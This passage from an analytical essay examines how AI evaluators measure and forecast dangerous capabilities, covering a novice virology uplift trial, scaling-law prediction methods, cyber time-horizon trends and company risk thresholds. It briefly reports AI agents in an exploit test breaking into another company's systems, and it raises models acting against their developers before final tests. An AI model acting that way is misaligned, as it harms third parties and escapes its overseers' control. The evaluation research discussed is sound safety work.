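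This reading treats an undetected effect as no effect, and it also treats completing the trial's tasks as completing the whole project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried the product of one task into the next. Even the nine people who completed the core sequence had not made a virus from start to finish. The primary outcome therefore measures only partial progress on a longer project, and anyone who thinks partial progress is irrelevant should discount it too. The trial also stopped after eight weeks, whereas a person with bad intentions could continue, or find someone to do the part they couldn't.

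On the other reading, the partial gains are early signs that a threshold is getting closer. In cell culture, AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. In the other tasks, more of them got started. If novices are moving through the steps faster, many of them might finish with somewhat better models or a few more weeks.

But a lead in the early steps turns into completions only if AI also helps with the late ones. For three tasks, the published figures show how many people reached the milestone and how many of those went on to finish:

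| Task | Reached the milestone (AI, internet) | Finished (AI, internet) | Finished, of those who reached the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 58, 49 | 53, 42 | 91%, 86% |
| Molecular cloning | 22, 18 | 12, 14 | 55%, 78% |
| RNA quantification | 14, 7 | 8, 5 | 57%, 71% |

The AI group's early lead lasted to the end in cell culture, shrank in RNA quantification and disappeared in cloning. The numbers are small, and the last column no longer compares randomly assigned groups. If AI helps weaker participants reach the milestone, a smaller share of those who reach it will finish, even if AI keeps helping all of them. Still, the table doesn't generally support the idea that people who get further with AI are close to finishing.

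Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Several experiments would help show which of the two readings is right. A longer trial would show whether AI users who were ahead at eight weeks finish in the following months or stay stuck at the same step. Repeating the tasks with newer models would show whether completions rise after partial scores do, and the result would be more convincing if the researchers named in advance the partial score they expected to matter. Researchers could also start some people at the late steps, with the earlier work already done, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. This would show whether AI helps with the steps that decide completion, without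 differences in who gets that far skewing the comparison.

### Other laboratory findings, and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sounds more confident that AI helps in the laboratory. It says that novices in the institute's internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no completion rates. Without a comparison group, success with AI is weak evidence of uplift, since more than half of Active Site's internet group managed cell culture without AI. The link between use and success may also arise because determined people both ask more questions and work harder. In Active Site's trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at cell culture, though that estimate was imprecise too.

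The institute does report that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as those with only the internet. If 20% had managed it without AI, for example, those odds would mean 54% managed it with AI, which is 2.7 times the proportion, not 4.7. The 2025 trial also gives good reason not to assume that a written plan leads to finished work.

Computer-based tests show the same gap. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, including a hard test of virology troubleshooting. According to Hindustan Times, novices with AI scored 28% on that test and leading experts scored 22%, but the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices' answers evidently left out much of what the models could provide. Uplift could therefore rise as users get better at prompting, even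 if the models don't improve.

The 5.2% completion rate is for models released by August 2025, which are now well behind the best. In an essay for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial calls the result very informative but warns that trials like this may underestimate what AI can do in real use, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The co-author proposes repeating such trials about every six months, and puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million. Active Site has a new study of novices under way for 2026. According to MATS's *Active Site*, a page advertising research fellowships, the study is expected to supply chat logs, notebooks and results for each task, which would allow a direct comparison with the 2025 results.

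A repeat of the same size could easily miss a real change. After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial with about 76 people per group would detect a true rate of 12% only about a third of the time, so it would probably find no significant difference even in 2030. To detect a change of that size by counting completions, researchers would need many more participants, or would need to give them enough extra time that finishing is no longer so rare.

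## Whether a threshold can be seen coming

When Wei defended pass-or-fail scores in 2023, he left open whether researchers could predict when a much larger model's exact-match score would jump. They would use the loss and accuracy of many small models to predict the larger model's loss, then work out from that loss when the jump would come. Wei thought it reasonable to expect a jump eventually if a surrogate measure kept improving, but nobody had studied how accurately anyone could predict its timing.

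### Predicting the loss, then the score

In the method Wei described, researchers train a series of small models and fit a curve showing how loss falls as computing power grows. They fit a second curve showing how the score on a task depends on the loss. Then they use the first curve to predict the large model's loss and the second to turn that loss into a predicted score.

The second curve is the main obstacle to prediction. If every model so far has scored zero, the curve is flat, and we can't tell from it where it will bend. Even when scores have begun to move, they often follow no simple curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

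Some of this irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. On a set of common-sense questions, one research group's models scored steadily higher as loss fell, while another group's scores went up and down, but the two groups had offered different numbers of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was hidden because the models were too similar in loss.

A developer can predict its own models better than an outsider can. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, models that trained on the same data and reached the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But developers often change the data between generations, and this loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning.

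Schaeffer, the lead author of the mirage paper, has since helped explain why the second curve is so unreliable for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed each step of the calculation from loss to accuracy. The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer out of everything it could write. It then counts only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Finally, it checks whether the right option has the highest probability.

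The rescaled score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change with scale too. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as one might have forecast from the loss, but the model now gets the question wrong.

For about 90% of a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power. After the rescaling, that was true of only about 40%. Switching to accuracy weakened the link further, and switching to the Brier score did almost nothing to restore it. The mirage paper had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear, so this result, from some of the same researchers, adds the important qualification that a score can change smoothly and still be hard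 to predict.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and predicted accuracy directly from the training budget for models of up to 17 billion parameters. This worked better than the two-curve method, in which errors in the first curve carry over into the second. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of earlier models. Its predictions on 66 tasks were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

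Those results are good for a developer who wants to know roughly how capable the next model will be, but less useful to someone worried about one dangerous task, because a low average error can hide one large error. If 65 of the 66 predictions were wrong by one point each, the last could be wrong by 66 points and the average error would still be below 1.99 points.

### Measuring success rates that look like zero

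A forecaster can also keep the pass-or-fail score and measure it more finely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had small models attempt each question repeatedly until they passed once or twice, then divided passes by attempts to estimate the success rate. They stopped at about 100,000 attempts per question, so they could detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

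They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found that success on several tasks followed

success(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive. This has the same form as the mirage paper's formula for getting every token of an answer right. From the smaller models, they predicted the largest one's score on a programming test before training it, and the result differed from the prediction by only 0.05%.

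A made-up example shows how much warning this could give. One model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts, and a model ten times larger solves it once in 1,000. Both would almost certainly score zero on a fifty-question test. But from those two success rates, the formula predicts a rate of about 1.6% after another tenfold increase in size, 8% after the next, and 22% after the one after that.

On some tasks, though, success rose faster with model size than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. The rise is smooth, so a tester would see it happening, but a forecast from the smallest models would put the threshold too late, which is more dangerous than putting it too early. The method also doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing among four options is already right 25% of the time.

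Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such forecasts are reliable, using small Pythia models and 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. On the easier benchmark, a forecast based on computing power was reliable if the largest model used to make it had at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. The typical error was then about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, so a true rate of 10% would typically be predicted as between about 8% and 13%.

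They also tried a surrogate measure, the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. The curve linking this probability to the success rate hardly changed even when they fitted it only to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computing power. This is close to what Wei had asked for, although the predictions were no more accurate overall than the others. A tester also needs a correct solution, and for an attack on a network with no planted route, like Zero Energy, none exists until somebody has broken in.

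The larger obstacle for dangerous tasks is cost. A computer can check 100,000 short programs cheaply, but GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy had a median cost of $429, and 100,000 attempts at that price would cost nearly $43 million. If testers know the stages of a task, they can start the agent at each stage and multiply its success rates. An agent that gets through each of three stages 5% of the time completes the whole task about once in 8,000 attempts, but twenty attempts at a stage are enough to expect one success there. The estimate can be wrong if starting at stage three gives the agent something a real attacker would have to find.

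Repeating a test even a modest number of times helps. Anthropic ran its cyber tests many times to better represent a motivated attacker, and found that even models several generations old performed impressively.

### Training a small model on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, addressed the hardest case, in which every available model still does no better than guessing. Their method depends on fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat guessing at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and the more examples it trains on, the higher the loss at which this happens.

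The researchers saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model at many points in its training and fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the loss at which performance began to rise. They then fitted a curve to these losses and extended it down to the few examples a user might put in a prompt. This predicted the loss at which a model with no fine-tuning should begin to succeed, and they checked the prediction against models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

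The predictions came close on all four benchmarks, but some worked further ahead than others. For exam questions and school mathematics, the researchers could predict the turning point from models with about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it. For common-sense questions and judgements of grammar, they needed about half. If a developer quadrupled its computing power each year, it would get about a year's notice for the first two and six or seven months for the others.

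In a harder trial, the researchers predicted that the Llama 2 models, which almost never solved problems from a difficult programming benchmark, would start solving them at about 325 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion, so nobody could check the prediction. The researchers warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Using the method on a dangerous task means teaching a model to do that task, so the tester has to keep the fine-tuned copies secure.

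### Extending the record of past agents

Most forecasts about agents use a simpler method: they plot past results against time and extend the line. In February 2025, one group of researchers used models' release dates to predict their ratings in a contest where people compare chatbots' answers, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was somewhat too high, but it would have been good enough for most plans.

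Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of the same year:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
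| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

These people were unusually bullish about AI, but they still underestimated progress on the cybersecurity benchmark by 20 points. Bullish forecasters overestimated progress on programming, however. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the project's scenario put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, when the actual best was 74.5%.

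Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. The average squared error of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the contrast with the table is what one would expect if an average over many tasks is easier to predict than a single threshold.

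AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a trend can go out of date. In November 2025 the institute estimated that models' 80% time horizon on security tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

Whether the horizon doubles every eight months or every 4.7 months changes the forecast by more than a year. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 4.9 doublings, which would end around the end of 2028 at the slower rate and in August 2027 at the faster one. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more.

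Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI timed few human experts on them. But the February estimate had looked solid, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This check shows whether one unusual result is driving a past trend, not whether the trend will continue. AISI warns that its evidence can't be used to predict when AI will reach any particular threshold.

Changing the test can also change the forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' time horizons on the old and new versions of METR's task suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A seven-month doubling time on the old suite would therefore become 5.8 months on the new one, even if no model had improved faster. Because the comparison covers only seven models, the true figure could be anywhere from 5.0 to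 6.9 months.

Costa also found that only seven of 62 important AI systems had both a public estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models in the sample from 2026 had a computation estimate. Outsiders therefore have very little recent data for predicting ability from computing power, whereas the developers have their own.

### The gap that a warning needs

Many safety plans rely on a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one, rather than on a predicted date. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this works only if the gap between the two abilities is large enough, and that nobody has good grounds for assuming it is.

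The gap between the precursor and the danger has to be at least as long as the time between tests plus the time it takes to respond. Suppose the precursor is completing one-hour security tasks and the danger begins at eight hours, which is three doublings away. A developer that tests every six months and needs nine months to build safeguards needs a gap of 15 months in the worst case. The gap would last 24 months at AISI's November estimate of an eight-month doubling time, but only about 14 months at its February estimate of 4.7 months. The developer could then run out of time before its safeguards were ready.

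Barnett and Thiergart describe other ways the warning could fail to come. The precursor may not come first, because a single improvement could produce both abilities together. A research breakthrough could skip the expected sequence, or someone could find a better way to use an existing model. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common memory flaw. When other researchers gave it better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them within several attempts. Tests run only when a new model appears would have missed this change, because the model was the same.

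They conclude that these limits are fundamental as long as testers judge models only by their behaviour. Their argument shows that nobody can guarantee a warning, which is weaker than showing that there will usually be none. Step counts did give a warning on The Last Ones, whereas the successes on Zero Energy surprised AISI.

A missed warning also matters more for some dangers than for others. A developer worried about misuse can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting against its developer's wishes could cause harm during training or internal use, before the final tests.

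### Company thresholds and the tests behind them

AI companies' safety frameworks often define their most serious thresholds by what a model can complete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

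A model that almost builds a working exploit meets neither condition, so this policy is close to Wei's view. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the flaws used there in training, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws to do so. In expert-led tests, it built a complete attack that broke out of a protected browser and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

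Each of those exploits either worked or didn't, but deciding that Astra had crossed the threshold still took judgement. The definition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number. In its announcement, OpenAI described the finished attacks but not how many attempts they took. A threshold defined by finished outcomes can therefore be as open to interpretation as a partial-credit score, unless the company sets the targets and the required success rate in advance.

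OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026, so the gap between the two levels was about seven months. OpenAI used some of that time to strengthen its safeguards, delaying parts of Astra's development and release. A company that needed nine months, as in the example above, would not have finished in time.

Testing for the finished outcome can also be too dangerous, too expensive or unethical. OpenAI describes an incident in which AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus to see whether a chatbot helps, so Active Site's trial used low-risk materials, and even that was expensive. In such cases, even people who think that only the finished outcome matters have to rely on partial tests.

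*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to make the substitution. Researchers would use past human trials to learn how well cheap benchmark scores predict uplift, then estimate each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the estimate passed a set level. The idea is sensible, but each trial provides only one or two data points, and the largest trial was too imprecise to distinguish a modest benefit from none. So for some years, researchers would be using benchmark scores to predict uplift that nobody has measured well.

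### When every strong model passes

A pass-or-fail score can also hide differences among strong models. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of Anthropic's test results, gives both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview 100% on 35 of Cybench's challenges, but of the two, only Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) scored the same results in different ways in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests, each with a numerical score. By that score, the ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups. When the researchers instead gave a pass for matching the median human contestant, all ten became indistinguishable, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant.

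Raising the pass mark so that a model had to match the contest's winner separated the newest models again, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task. A single pass mark shows differences only among models near it. Partial credit that stopped at the pass mark didn't help either. The models separated only when the score also counted how far they exceeded the pass mark.

Many dangerous tasks have no measurable result beyond success or failure. For example, an attacker either has control of a machine or doesn't. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, Dong and colleagues found only 18 that compare a quantity with a pass mark. But agents can still differ in the resources they use on pass-or-fail tasks. Among six leading agents whose Terminal-Bench scores were statistically tied, the median number of tokens per run varied by a factor of seven.

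### What an evaluator could report

Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the pass rate first, then quality, then cost, without blending them into one number. A similar approach would suit tests of dangerous abilities, because people who disagree about which score matters could each find the one they want. Here are invented results for two models on a 32-step attack:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
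| Completed alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 95% interval for the completion rate | 0% to 17% | 0% to 17% |
| Median steps completed | 9 | 25 |
| Where runs stopped | Between steps 4 and 15 | 17 of 20 at step 26 |
| Cost per run | $400 | $60 |
| Completed with up to an hour of expert help | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average expert time used per run | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |

Both models score zero on a pass-or-fail test after failing all 20 attempts. Either might still succeed as often as one time in six, which is the upper limit of the interval. More attempts could lower that limit, to about 4% after 100 failures in a row.

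The other rows show that Model B is much more dangerous. It seems to lack one skill, and a person who has that skill can already use the model to finish the attack. Twenty assisted runs would cost $1,200, take four hours of expert time, and produce 16 finished attacks, or $75 and 15 minutes per success. That figure matters even if only finished attacks count.

The evaluator should also say why the runs stopped. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that low scores can come from incidental failures instead of a lack of ability. If Model B stopped at step 26 because a program in the test network had crashed, the next test could show 17 completions even if the model hadn't changed. If it stopped because it couldn't analyse unfamiliar software, the evaluator could test that skill separately in each new model, many times and at low cost.

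Some of these details shouldn't be public. If everyone knew that Model B fails only at step 26, and what that step requires, an attacker would know what kind of expert to hire. An evaluator could publish the completion rates, the costs and the amount of human help, but give the exact step only to the developer and the people who defend such networks.
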